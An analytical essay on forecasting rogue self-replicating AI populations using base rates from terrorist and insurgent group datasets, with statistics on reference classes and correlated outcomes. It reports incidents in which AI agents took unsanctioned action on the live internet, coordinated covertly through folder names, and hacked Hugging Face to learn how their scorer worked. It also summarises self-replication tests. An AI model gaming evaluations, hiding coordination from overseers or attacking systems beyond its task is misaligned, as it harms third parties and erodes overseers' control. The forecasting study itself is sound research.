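# Choosing a reference class of human armed groups for forecasting rogue AI populations

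## What is being forecast and how reference classes work

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that maintains and multiplies itself outside the control of any developer or user. A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Many copies can share the same weights, the large file of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has that file can run it on suitable hardware. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a rogue AI population exists, so some forecasters have turned to the human organisations that look most like one, which are insurgencies, terrorist groups and violent criminal organisations. These are all armed groups, meaning organised non-state bodies that use violence. Like a rogue AI population, an armed group starts small, lives on resources that it must earn or steal, and has to survive while a state hunts it. Knowing how often armed groups grew dangerous would give forecasters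 a starting number for the AI case.

Armed groups range from a four-person cell that police arrest within weeks to a movement that captures a capital city, so the base rate depends heavily on which groups the forecaster counts.

If a rogue AI population forms, how likely is it to remain a nuisance, and how likely is it to threaten a state? Roughly, a nuisance population commits fraud, steals computing power and breaks into badly defended systems, and police, companies and network operators deal with it as they deal with other crime. A population that threatens a state could make a government lose control of essential territory, institutions or infrastructure.

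The forecast supposes that a rogue AI population has already formed. The chance that one ever threatens a state is the chance that one forms multiplied by the chance that it then escalates. With made-up figures, a 20% chance of formation and a 5% chance of escalation give 1% overall. Tests of AI models are mostly evidence about formation, while the record of armed groups is evidence only about escalation, because every group in it had already formed.

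### How close AI systems are to sustaining themselves

Most of what made the news in 2026 falls outside the definition. In November, Google's threat analysts described a server on which AI agents worked out the flaws in popular web applications from newly released patches, then wrote and launched attacks with no human in the loop. This case doesn't fit the definition because a person had set up the server and was using the agents as a tool. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the configuration file had comments in Russian, and the choice of victims suggested an operator interested in French media and education sites.

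An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, comes closer. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cyber security challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Control failed, but AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, and a group of rogue agents counts as a population only if it survives being discovered.

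Researchers have mostly tested the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, splits replication into component tasks such as obtaining computing power, placing a copy on it and keeping access to it. AISI tested seven frontier models and found that the best five did consistently well at obtaining compute but struggled with the other two tasks. It also declined to claim that a model that passed every component could carry out the whole sequence. Even a model that usually passes each component could often fail the sequence. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed together only about 35% of the time.

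Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. For its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), it instructed agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there, which would then try to do the same on the next machine. One chain ran through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within twelve months the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

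The 81% figure measures how reliably a strong model can install a different one, because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and instead installed Qwen, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Palisade also fed its results into a simulator, which produced 13,000 replicas from a single start in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an endless supply of targets like those in the test, which had weak defences and which the agents did not have to find. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, put the limitations more bluntly. He said that the test environments were "like soft jelly", that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be conspicuous,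 and that he knew of no case outside test environments.

The newest results come from tests that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published on 12 October 2026 on whether small models could run on cheap household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the team split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across fifteen Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran it at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of one, so a thousand-token reply would take about 43 minutes. In a separate test on an emulated network of eight devices, an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four runs out of five. No other open model in the test did so, and Anthropic had made the break-in trivial, so it too describes the result as an upper bound. The TV boxes ran a different model from the one that spread,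 and Anthropic acknowledges that no model can yet do both. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete them all. Anthropic expects them to succeed by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's paper technically interesting but "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in the same article that the scenario was reasonable to consider but shouldn't be treated as a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely it is. Anthropic did predict that agents would run on all types of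 hardware, "including some that aren't under human control", according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, though the company noted that this went beyond its experiments. Jack Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a working prototype of sorts, a research virus built at the University of Toronto and elsewhere that runs its AI model on the graphics processors of the machines it infects and uses the model to plan further infections.

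The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighs two studies from 2025, one weakly in favour of the capability and one weakly against. Neither showed sustained replication through realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and escaping detection. The 2026 tests strengthen the evidence on copying, but only under easy conditions. They provide much less evidence on whether copies can survive while someone is looking for them, which is the half of the definition that armed groups have experience with. As of mid-November 2026, there was no public confirmation of a self-sustaining population.

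### The outside view

With no cases to observe, a forecaster can use either of two approaches that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s, and that Kahneman later called the "inside view" and the "outside view". A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the particulars of the case. For a rogue AI population, that means asking how the copies would pay for hardware, how fast they would spread and what a government would try against them, then predicting what would follow. Taking the outside view means temporarily setting those details aside and asking how similar cases have usually turned out. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the outside view as a corrective, because people who reason only from a plan tend to overlook the many ways it can go wrong.

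Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases similar to the new one, called the reference class, and finds out how outcomes in that class were distributed. The forecaster then places the new case within that distribution, adjusting for whatever makes it unusual. An outcome's base rate is its frequency in the class.

*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of teaching material on forecasting, shows the procedure on an easy question. In November 2021, how likely was it that Joe Biden would still be president three years later? The chapter starts with all presidential terms, of which 49 out of 58, or 84%, ran their full length. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding presidents who left office sooner than that gives 49 out of 53, or 92%. Using a life table for men of 78 instead gives about 85%. The three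 estimates differ by at most eight percentage points, which is close enough to be useful.

### When reasonable classes disagree

Different reference classes can give different probabilities for the same case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a philosophers' example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid and the rest sneaked in. Ten of the thousand were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian Boy Scout who attended. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on scouts and 33% based on Canadians. All three frequencies are correct, and Alfred belongs to all three classes.

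This is the reference class problem. Write F for the outcome and S₁ and S₂ for two classes that both contain the case, where neither class lies wholly inside the other. The problem arises whenever

Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂).

The condition that neither class lies inside the other rules out the 99% figure for all attendees. The scouts and the Canadians at the rodeo are both subsets of the attendees, and it seems sensible to prefer the more specific information. That leaves 10% and 33%, and neither is more specific than the other.

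Roth and Tolbert trace the idea to the first half of the twentieth century, when the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the classic advice to use the most specific class for which there are reliable data. For Alfred, that class would be Canadian Boy Scouts, but he is its only member. The advice often runs into this problem. A forecaster who requires past cases to resemble the new one in every respect will find none, and one who relaxes the requirement has to choose which resemblances to give up, a choice the data do not determine.

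The three percentages can't settle whether Alfred paid, but the counts in the story can. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid. At least one payer must therefore be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. Reasoning from how the details of a case fit together can give a better answer than a base rate, which is a reason not to discard the inside view.

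In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem, which had a reputation as a defect of the theory that probabilities are frequencies, arises in some version for every theory of probability with any practical content. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, there is no unconditional probability that Alfred sneaked in. There is one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two do not contradict each other. This removes the paradox, but Hájek conceded that it leaves open which probability to act on, so the man at the gate still doesn't know whether to ask for Alfred's ticket. The reply is useful to forecasters because it means that "a 5% chance of escalation" is incomplete until they specify the kind of group it applies to.

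Roth and Tolbert's own contribution is to show when data can help. Suppose two statistical models estimate the risk that each of thousands of hospital patients will return within twelve weeks, and in every reference class checked so far, each model's average prediction is close to the actual frequency. The models may still disagree about many individual patients. The patients to whom one model assigns a clearly higher risk than the other does are themselves a reference class, and the hospital can count how many of them came back. The count cannot match both models, so at least one of them is wrong, and the statistician now knows where to correct it. Repeating this process shrinks the group of patients on whom the models seriously disagree until it hardly matters. Roth and Tolbert conclude that the problem diminishes when one makes many predictions but remains when one makes a single prediction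 about a single case.

Past cases can test only part of a rogue AI forecast based on armed groups. There have been many armed groups, and most have ended, so researchers can compare rival models of escalation against their records and reject the worse one. These comparisons can't show whether a rogue AI population belongs in the same class as armed groups, because there are no finished AI cases to count. Forecasters have to make that step by judgement, even if they reject the objection that AI risk has no reference class at all.

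Judgement of this sort is easy to abuse. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance in the 2016 election. The article put him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but could never be president, so by definition no member had ever won. A forecaster of rogue AI could make the same mistake with "programs that someone can always switch off" or "adversaries too clever for any government", since each definition assumes the outcome. The chapter suggests either keeping the class simple and adjusting only for factors that are obviously important and objective, or averaging over many classes so that no single choice dominates.

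### The insurgency comparison at work

People usually compare rogue AI populations to insurgencies to judge whether anyone could shut them down. Suppose the AI copies are about as capable as skilled people and have some money. They would need to get processors, keep them running, and avoid whoever is trying to find them. Processors are scattered all over the world, and some sellers do little to vet buyers. If the copies worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one did not lead to the next, the authorities would face something like an insurgent movement or a network of hackers. Governments have found those very hard to wipe out completely, even at great expense.

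The careful version of the argument does not claim that the copies could acquire a sizeable share of the world's processors, keep up with commercial AI developers, or take over anything. A decent reply to it is that larger populations are harder to hide, because more copies leave more traces and have to pay for more hardware, and payments for hardware are easier to police than most crime.

The careful form is appropriately modest, because "hard to eliminate" and "dangerous to a state" are separate outcomes with separate base rates, even within one class. A group can hold out in the mountains for decades and never come near the capital. A forecaster who conflates the two outcomes uses the frequency of survival as if it were the frequency of escalation. The survival claim also lacks a denominator, the total number of groups that could have survived. The insurgencies that come to mind are the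 ones that lasted long enough to become known.

There is a rival class close at hand, too. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that takes orders from whoever hijacked them, and Anthropic's October study used botnets for comparison. One of them, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Another, Mirai, shows what a clean-up can do. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports, against 74% where nobody notified the customer. So a forecaster who thinks of insurgents expects a long and costly campaign, while one who thinks of botnets expects most of the problem to be over in two weeks. A rogue AI population on hijacked hardware would fit both descriptions, much as Alfred was both a scout and a Canadian. (The botnet figure is also less comforting than it looks. If the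 remaining 8% can copy themselves, fewer than four doublings restore the original number.)

Other forecasts start from how a rogue AI population would grow. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a variation on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of AI progress. In it, a sufficiently capable model becomes open source in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it on purpose with instructions to copy itself, often with some cryptocurrency to start on. The copies earn money, legally or illegally, and spend most of it on more computing power. Governments scramble to respond but cannot remove all the copies without closing most data centres. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Of the first 100,000, 70% aim to make money, 20% wage cyberwarfare for states, 7% have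 miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive.

November 2026 has come, and no rogue copies have been confirmed. A few could have escaped notice, but not 100,000, with government task forces pursuing them and a brief public panic. The scenario's timing was wrong, though a writer who has to date every event will miss some. Some of the activity he described did occur, but people were behind it. Help Net Security reports that in 2026 attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI services, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. One botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours, until somebody revoked them.

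The absence of the predicted 100,000 in November is evidence against the scenario's estimate of how soon a population would form. It is not evidence about what a population would do afterwards, since none has had the chance to act. A forecaster who took it as proof that rogue AI stays harmless would be confusing formation with escalation, the two factors multiplied together in the forecast.

Ånestrand's figure is also hard to compare with the human record because he counts instances, while records of armed groups count organisations. He includes instances that still follow instructions and send their earnings to an owner, so long as they operate beyond anyone's control. A hundred thousand copies with the same weights might be a hundred thousand small criminals, several hundred gangs, or one very large organisation. If each group independently has a 1% chance of escalating, counting every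 copy as a group gives an expected thousand escalations, while counting all the copies as one group gives a 1% chance of a single escalation.

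## Deciding what counts as one group and what counts as escalation

To measure how often armed groups escalated, we have to decide what counts as one group and what counts as escalation. Civil war researchers have done more work on the second question, and the outcomes they use can be roughly ranked by degree of escalation. The right-hand column below is only a proposal.

| Outcome | Armed group | Rogue AI population |
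|---|---|---|
| Formed | Has a name, a command structure and a plan to use violence | Copies have started at least one further copy on hardware they obtained themselves, and no developer or user can stop them |
| Lasted a year | Still active more than a year later | Investigators still find running copies that descend from the first ones |
| Became viable | Keeps fighters in the field despite the government | Earns more than its computing costs, and regrows after a coordinated takedown |
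| Fought a civil war | Reaches a set number of battle deaths in a year | No direct counterpart. A substitute: a government loses an essential service or institution for 30 days while trying to get it back |
| Won | Takes the capital, or the territory it fought for | None |

The entry for a formed group follows *Armed group formation in civil war* (Shesterinina and Livesey, 2024), which takes its definition from the political scientist Paul Staniland and also requires that the group want political power. In Liberia, for example, the paper counts the National Patriotic Front, which set out to challenge the government, but not the armed groups that were mainly extracting natural resources for profit. That requirement fits rogue AI poorly, because most of the rogue copies in Ånestrand's scenario are trying to make money. A forecaster who expects something similar needs to include criminal groups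 in the reference class.

The political scientist Janet Lewis uses "viable" to mean, roughly, that a rebel group can pose at least a minimal threat to the government for some months. The AI version replaces fighters with income and adds the test of surviving a takedown.

Groups don't always go through the stages of escalation in order. The *Appendix* to Shesterinina and Livesey's article lists the year each group formed and the year it first met a battle-deaths threshold. For Augusto Pinochet's faction of the Chilean military, both years are 1973, which is also the year it took power. A forecaster who multiplies the chance that a group lasts a year by the chance that a group that lasted a year reaches civil war will leave out every group that succeeds as quickly as Pinochet's did.

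### Violence thresholds

Researchers usually identify civil wars by counting deaths. The most widely used count comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), whose joint dataset covers 1946 to 2025. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines an armed conflict as fighting between a government and an opposition group that has announced a name, with at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in a year is classed as a war. Thirteen conflicts reached that threshold in 2025, the most since 1992, according to Uppsala University. Some researchers use 100 deaths instead. Our World in Data notes that others require 500 or 1,000, either in one year or in total, and that some datasets include disputes in which nobody died.

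Any threshold produces odd results at the edges, and Pettersson acknowledges them. Thirty deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but thirty between November and February may not, because deaths are counted by calendar year. In Northern Ireland in 1998, the Omagh bombing alone was enough to pass the threshold. If two rebel groups are fighting the same government over the same issue and each fight kills 20 people, the dataset records no conflict, but it would include a single group whose fight kills 25.

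Applying the test to software raises larger problems. A rogue AI population that cut off a country's electricity for a month could kill a great many people without causing one battle death, and deleting a million copies would add nothing to the count. The table therefore includes a substitute test. Its thirty-day threshold is as arbitrary as the threshold of 25 deaths. A more serious defect is that nobody has checked the record of armed groups to see how many met the substitute test. Many insurgencies have killed 25 people a year without taking anything essential from a government, so the human rate of reaching 25 deaths is probably too high a starting point for the AI question. The rate of reaching 1,000 is probably closer, though a population good at breaking into computers might find a power grid an easier target than an army.

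Nobody could count victories by rogue AIs the way they count rebel victories. Rebels who capture the capital visibly become the government. AI copies that wanted only to have processors and be left alone might never seize anything like a capital, and if they controlled a state by manipulating its officials, outsiders might not find out.

### Seven hundred agents or one group?

Even the number of human groups isn't always obvious. The Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan has two rows in the *Appendix*, one for Uzbekistan and one for Tajikistan, so counting rows counts it twice. Copies of an AI model make the problem far worse. Whether a forecaster counts each copy as a group or all of them as one, as with Ånestrand's 100,000 copies, can change the forecast more than any historical evidence does.

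The best test case is an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks it was using to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own task and budget, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They found that agents had worked out how to leave each other messages in the folder names of a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

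OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. But the collective was not a rogue AI population, because OpenAI had started the agents on its own machines and most of the agents that organised the attack stopped when their runs ended.

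If joining the attack counts as escalation, several different escalation rates are correct for the same week, depending on what is counted. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined. But many of the 1,200 were not running when the attack took off, and METR found that over 90% joined among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. As a share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, those that joined were a few percent at most. If the board was one group, then one group out of one escalated.

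The board had much of what Shesterinina and Livesey look for in a single organisation. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also adopted conventions such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid wrecking each other's work. These did not always work well, and in one case an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

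### How many independent cases there are

Statisticians meet the same difficulty in surveys. Ten interviews in one household tell a pollster less than ten interviews in ten households, because people who live together tend to answer alike. The correction is the effective number of independent cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of copies and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. At r = 0 the copies behave independently, and at r = 1 they all do the same thing.

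The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent outcomes each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair instead has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent outcomes whose average would have that same variance.

For the 700 attackers, r = 0.5 gives 700/350.5, or about 2 independent cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only about 10, and 0.01 leaves about 88. Adding more copies soon stops raising n_eff by much because it can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a million agents would count as only about two independent cases.

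Nobody has measured r for these agents, and it can't be estimated from one incident. When over 90% of the agents join an attack, they may be highly correlated, or each may independently have had a 90% chance of joining. Only repeated incidents would distinguish the two, since correlated agents would nearly all join in some and nearly all stay out in others. METR does have evidence of common causes. Participation on the board climbed from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, which is unlikely if the agents were deciding independently. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked. (AI agents did that classification, METR lacked the time to check it carefully, and the sample contains only agents that joined.) The agents' failures were also correlated, since a large fraction of them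 stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them.

Shared weights are an obvious reason to expect a high r, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran a single unreleased research model. Copies with the same weights have the same skills, blind spots and inclinations, so they tend to make similar choices in similar situations. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used, and about five hours later a different agent had the same idea. As far as METR can tell, the second agent had not seen the first mailbox. This sameness also helps the defenders, because a method that detects or tricks one copy will probably work on the rest.

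But shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because the other 5% of the attackers ran a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and they joined too. The agents also had a problem in common. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These are 22% of the set, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process.

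Differences in the copies' circumstances should lower r. In the incident, budgets and roles varied, and at least one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part. Copies in a rogue AI population could differ much more. They might have different owners, run on hardware in different countries, or be unable to communicate, and further training could make their weights diverge. But separation has to be thorough. On 19 July, in another test, agents running a third model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

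The correlation also depends on the outcome. Hosting companies might discover copies on unconnected servers nearly independently, even if the copies would almost always make the same decision about whether to attack a hospital. Correlation also doesn't measure the effects of cooperation. METR judged that the board reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ruined their chances of succeeding at their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Treating 700 coordinated agents as one group reduces the number of cases, but it should also raise the estimate of what that group can do.

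A workable rule is to count copies as one group if they share money, tools or instructions, and as separate groups if they share none of these, though separate groups may still be correlated. By this rule, the Hugging Face attackers were one group.

### The chance per group and the chance of at least one

Suppose that N groups form and each has a probability p of escalating. If they are independent, the chance that at least one escalates is

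1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 100 groups each have a 1% chance of escalating, independently of one another, the chance that none escalates is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the groups are perfectly correlated, that chance is 1%, because either all of them escalate or none does.

When groups are neither independent nor perfectly correlated, r alone doesn't determine the chance of at least one escalation. Suppose there are 100 groups with r = 0.5, each with a 1% chance of escalating. Putting the effective number in place of N gives about 2%, while the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated outcomes, gives about 5%. If a coin toss decides whether all 100 groups act as one or each acts independently, the correlation is again 0.5, but the chance is halfway between 1% and 63%, or 32%. The effective number is good for judging how much evidence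 700 agents provide, but to estimate the chance of at least one escalation, a forecaster has to say why the groups would behave alike.

Much apparent disagreement about rogue AI could come from mixing up the probability that a given group escalates with the probability that at least one group does. A forecaster who gives each group a 1% chance of escalating agrees with one who gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent groups will escalate. Two forecasters may also both say 5% and wrongly think they agree. If one means 5% per group, the chance that at least one of 100 independent groups escalates is 99%. If the other means 5% for all 100 together, each group's chance is about 0.05%, which is lower than the first forecaster's estimate by a factor of about a hundred.

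The thresholds can hide disagreements in the same way. Someone who says that armed groups often escalate may mean 25 deaths, while someone who disagrees may mean 1,000.

### When the clock starts

A rate also needs a period, and it is hard to decide when that period starts. Pettersson gives each conflict two start dates, one for the first battle death and one for the day the conflict reached 25 battle deaths in a year. In Eritrea's conflict with Ethiopia, the first deaths came in September 1961, but the fighting did not reach the threshold until three years later.

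A group can reach the threshold decades after it forms. In the *Appendix*, Nepal's Maoists take one year, the Sandinistas in Nicaragua 16, and the African National Congress (ANC) 69, from 1912 to 1981. Of the twenty entries that the *Appendix* classes as insurgent in origin, seven met the threshold in the year they formed and five took twelve years or more. Four other groups are listed as meeting it the year before they formed, which suggests that the dates are imprecise. The list includes only groups that reached the threshold, so it can show how long escalation took but not how often it happened.

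The ANC took up arms only in 1961. Counting from 1912 gives one escalation in 69 years, while counting from 1961 gives one in 20 years, more than three times the yearly rate.

The Hugging Face attack has several possible starting points too. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking others to upload it. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the software store. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and on 8 July agents started the board they would use for the attack. The break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11 July. Escalation therefore took sixty days if counted from the first note, or less than three if counted from the new board. The choice of starting point also affects the number of groups, since the July agents might be a new group or a continuation of the old one. The earlier messages were gone, but OpenAI had trained the model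 behind most of the July agents while the earlier board was in use.

For a rogue AI population, the most sensible start date is when existing copies first launch another copy on hardware outside anyone's control. Starting later, such as at the first attack to make the news, leaves out populations that never got that far and makes escalation look too common. Starting earlier, such as at the first laboratory test in which a model copied itself, includes time before there was a population that could escalate. The forecast also needs an end date, perhaps five years after formation. Without one, a group that escalates only after 69 quiet years still counts as a positive case.

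## Base rates from records of terrorist, insurgent and criminal groups

In 1992 the political scientist David Rapoport wrote in an encyclopedia article that perhaps as many as 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year, and that nearly half of the rest end within ten years. He was making an educated guess, because nobody had yet built a comprehensive global dataset of terrorist groups. Dozens of books and articles repeated it. Some gave no citation, some cited one another, and one raised the figure to "well over 90 percent". In 2004 Rapoport narrowed the claim to left-wing groups, but most people citing him did not notice.

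If 90 percent of terrorist groups lasted less than a year, a forecaster could expect nine in ten rogue AI populations to be short-lived before considering anything specific to AI. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, tested the 90 percent claim against the eight largest global datasets. He excluded datasets that only include groups with a minimum number of attacks, because that rule removes the short-lived groups the claim is about.

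The eight datasets have three main sources. Three datasets, one by Laura Dugan, one by Joseph Young and Dugan, and one by Erin Miller, use the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a record of attacks since 1970. A fourth, by Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer, uses ITERATE, which covers only attacks with an international element, such as the bombing of a consulate. The other four use attack records from RAND, an American research organisation. Two of these come from *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) and *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2012). Jodi Vittori compiled the third, and Phillips compiled the fourth, for which he also used the GTD. The counts in the last two columns below are calculated from the percentages Phillips gives.

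| Dataset | Groups | Period | Source | Lasted a year or less | Lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 648 | 1968–2006 | RAND | 25% (162) | 486 |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 586 | 1970–2007 | RAND | 26% (152) | 434 |
| Phillips | 633 | 1987–2005 | RAND and GTD | 28% (177) | 456 |
| Vittori | 100, sampled from 897 | 1968–2007 | RAND | 59% (59) | 41 |
| Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer | 1,414 | 1968–2007 | ITERATE | 67% (947) | 467 |
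| Young and Dugan | 2,223 | 1970–2010 | GTD | 68% (1,512) | 711 |
| Miller | 2,437 | 1970–2013 | GTD | 71% (1,730) | 707 |
| Dugan | 2,013 | 1970–2007 | GTD | 74% (1,493) | 520 |

None of the eight datasets has a rate near 90%. Phillips offers their average, 52%, as a rough guide, but the rates fall into two clusters, one at 28% or below and the other at 59% or above, so the average doesn't represent any of the datasets. A forecaster has to decide which cluster is more credible.

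### Why the first-year failure rates differ

The lists differ mostly in how many short-lived groups they include. Dugan's has 520 groups that lasted more than a year and 1,493 that did not. Gaibulloev and Sandler's, which covers the same years, has 434 and about 152. The gap of more than a thousand short-lived groups probably arises partly because the smaller list misses some and partly because the larger one includes entries that were never separate groups.

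The smaller lists probably miss some groups. Until 1998, RAND recorded only international attacks, so its data could easily omit a domestic group that bombed a few post offices in 1975. Jones and Libicki add that the records come from media reports, and small groups are more likely to make the news in rich countries with many journalists. When Phillips drops the three lists with the lowest rates, the average across the remaining five is higher, at 68%.

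The larger lists probably also include entries that are not separate groups. The Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba appears in RAND's attack records under two spellings and an abbreviation, and Gaibulloev and Sandler merged such duplicates by hand. Duplicates raise the failure rate because a rarely used name looks like a group that soon vanished. Suppose 30 of 100 real groups last a year or less. If 50 of the others each appear once under a second name, the list has 150 entries, 80 of them apparently short-lived, and the failure rate rises from 30% to 53%. Some entries may also be cells of larger groups, or individuals who claimed an attack in the name of a nonexistent organisation.

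Researchers also disagree about when a group has ended. Gaibulloev and Sandler criticize some earlier studies for treating a gap of one to three years in a group's attacks as its end, and counting the group as new if it came back. The Basque separatist group ETA and Peru's Shining Path both took long breaks. Treating each break as an end records one durable group as several shorter-lived ones.

Rates can differ widely even between studies that use largely the same records. Vittori found a rate of 59%, while Jones and Libicki found 25%. Vittori used a random sample of 100 groups, so her figure could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the gap. Her full list had 897 groups and theirs had 648, so the rules for including a group seem to matter as much as the records.

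The higher cluster is the better starting point for rogue AI because a population needs to start only one further copy to count as formed. This is a low threshold, comparable to a single attack under a new name and similar to that of the GTD-based lists. A figure closer to 26% is more suitable when counting only populations that have become well known. Neither figure accounts for groups that never entered any dataset.

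### Survival after the first year

Rapoport also guessed that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year are gone by their tenth, and this guess has held up better. Phillips could check it in four datasets, where the share was 35%, 58%, 62% and 78%.

These figures imply that the risk of ending drops sharply after the first year. Let g be the share of first-year survivors that end before their tenth year. If the risk is the same in each of the nine years in between, the yearly risk h is

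h = 1 − (1 − g)^(1/9).

| Dataset | Ended in first year | Survivors that ended before year ten (g) | Implied yearly risk (h) | Reached ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 26% | 35% | 5% | 48% |
| Phillips | 28% | 58% | 9% | 30% |
| Jones and Libicki | 25% | 62% | 10% | 29% |
| Dugan | 74% | 78% | 15% | 6% |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies the two survival rates. Groups founded less than ten years before a dataset ends could not have reached ten years by then, and analysts can treat them differently. That may be why Jones and Libicki's data give 62% and Gaibulloev and Sandler's give 35%, even though Gaibulloev and Sandler took their start and end dates from Jones and Libicki.

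The average risk of collapse can fall as groups age even if no individual group becomes tougher. If some groups are fragile from the start and others are robust, the fragile ones collapse first, and the groups that remain have a lower average risk. Either way, a rogue AI population that was still running after a year should get a different forecast from one that had just formed.

Gaibulloev and Sandler estimated the yearly risk directly. Their method treats each year of each group's life as a separate observation and asks how likely the group was to end in that year, given that it had lasted until then:

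Pr(T = t | T ≥ t, x) = F(θ(t) + x·β).

Here T is the year the group ends, and x lists its characteristics, such as size and ideology. The weights β measure how much each characteristic matters, and θ(t) allows the risk to change with the group's age. F is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method also uses the 215 of the 586 groups that were still active in 2007, counting one survival for each year a group lasted.

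They found that groups were less likely to end in a given year if they were larger, were religious, varied their methods of attack, or had bases in several countries. Groups in landlocked countries were more likely to end.

A forecast for a rogue AI population depends far more on which dataset is used than on whether the population is compared to left-wing, ethnic or religious groups. Phillips found that left-wing groups had the highest first-year failure rate of the three in all four datasets that record motivation. But their rate is 29% in Jones and Libicki's data and 67% in Vittori's, while the three kinds of group differ by at most 12 percentage points within either dataset.

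### How 648 terrorist groups ended

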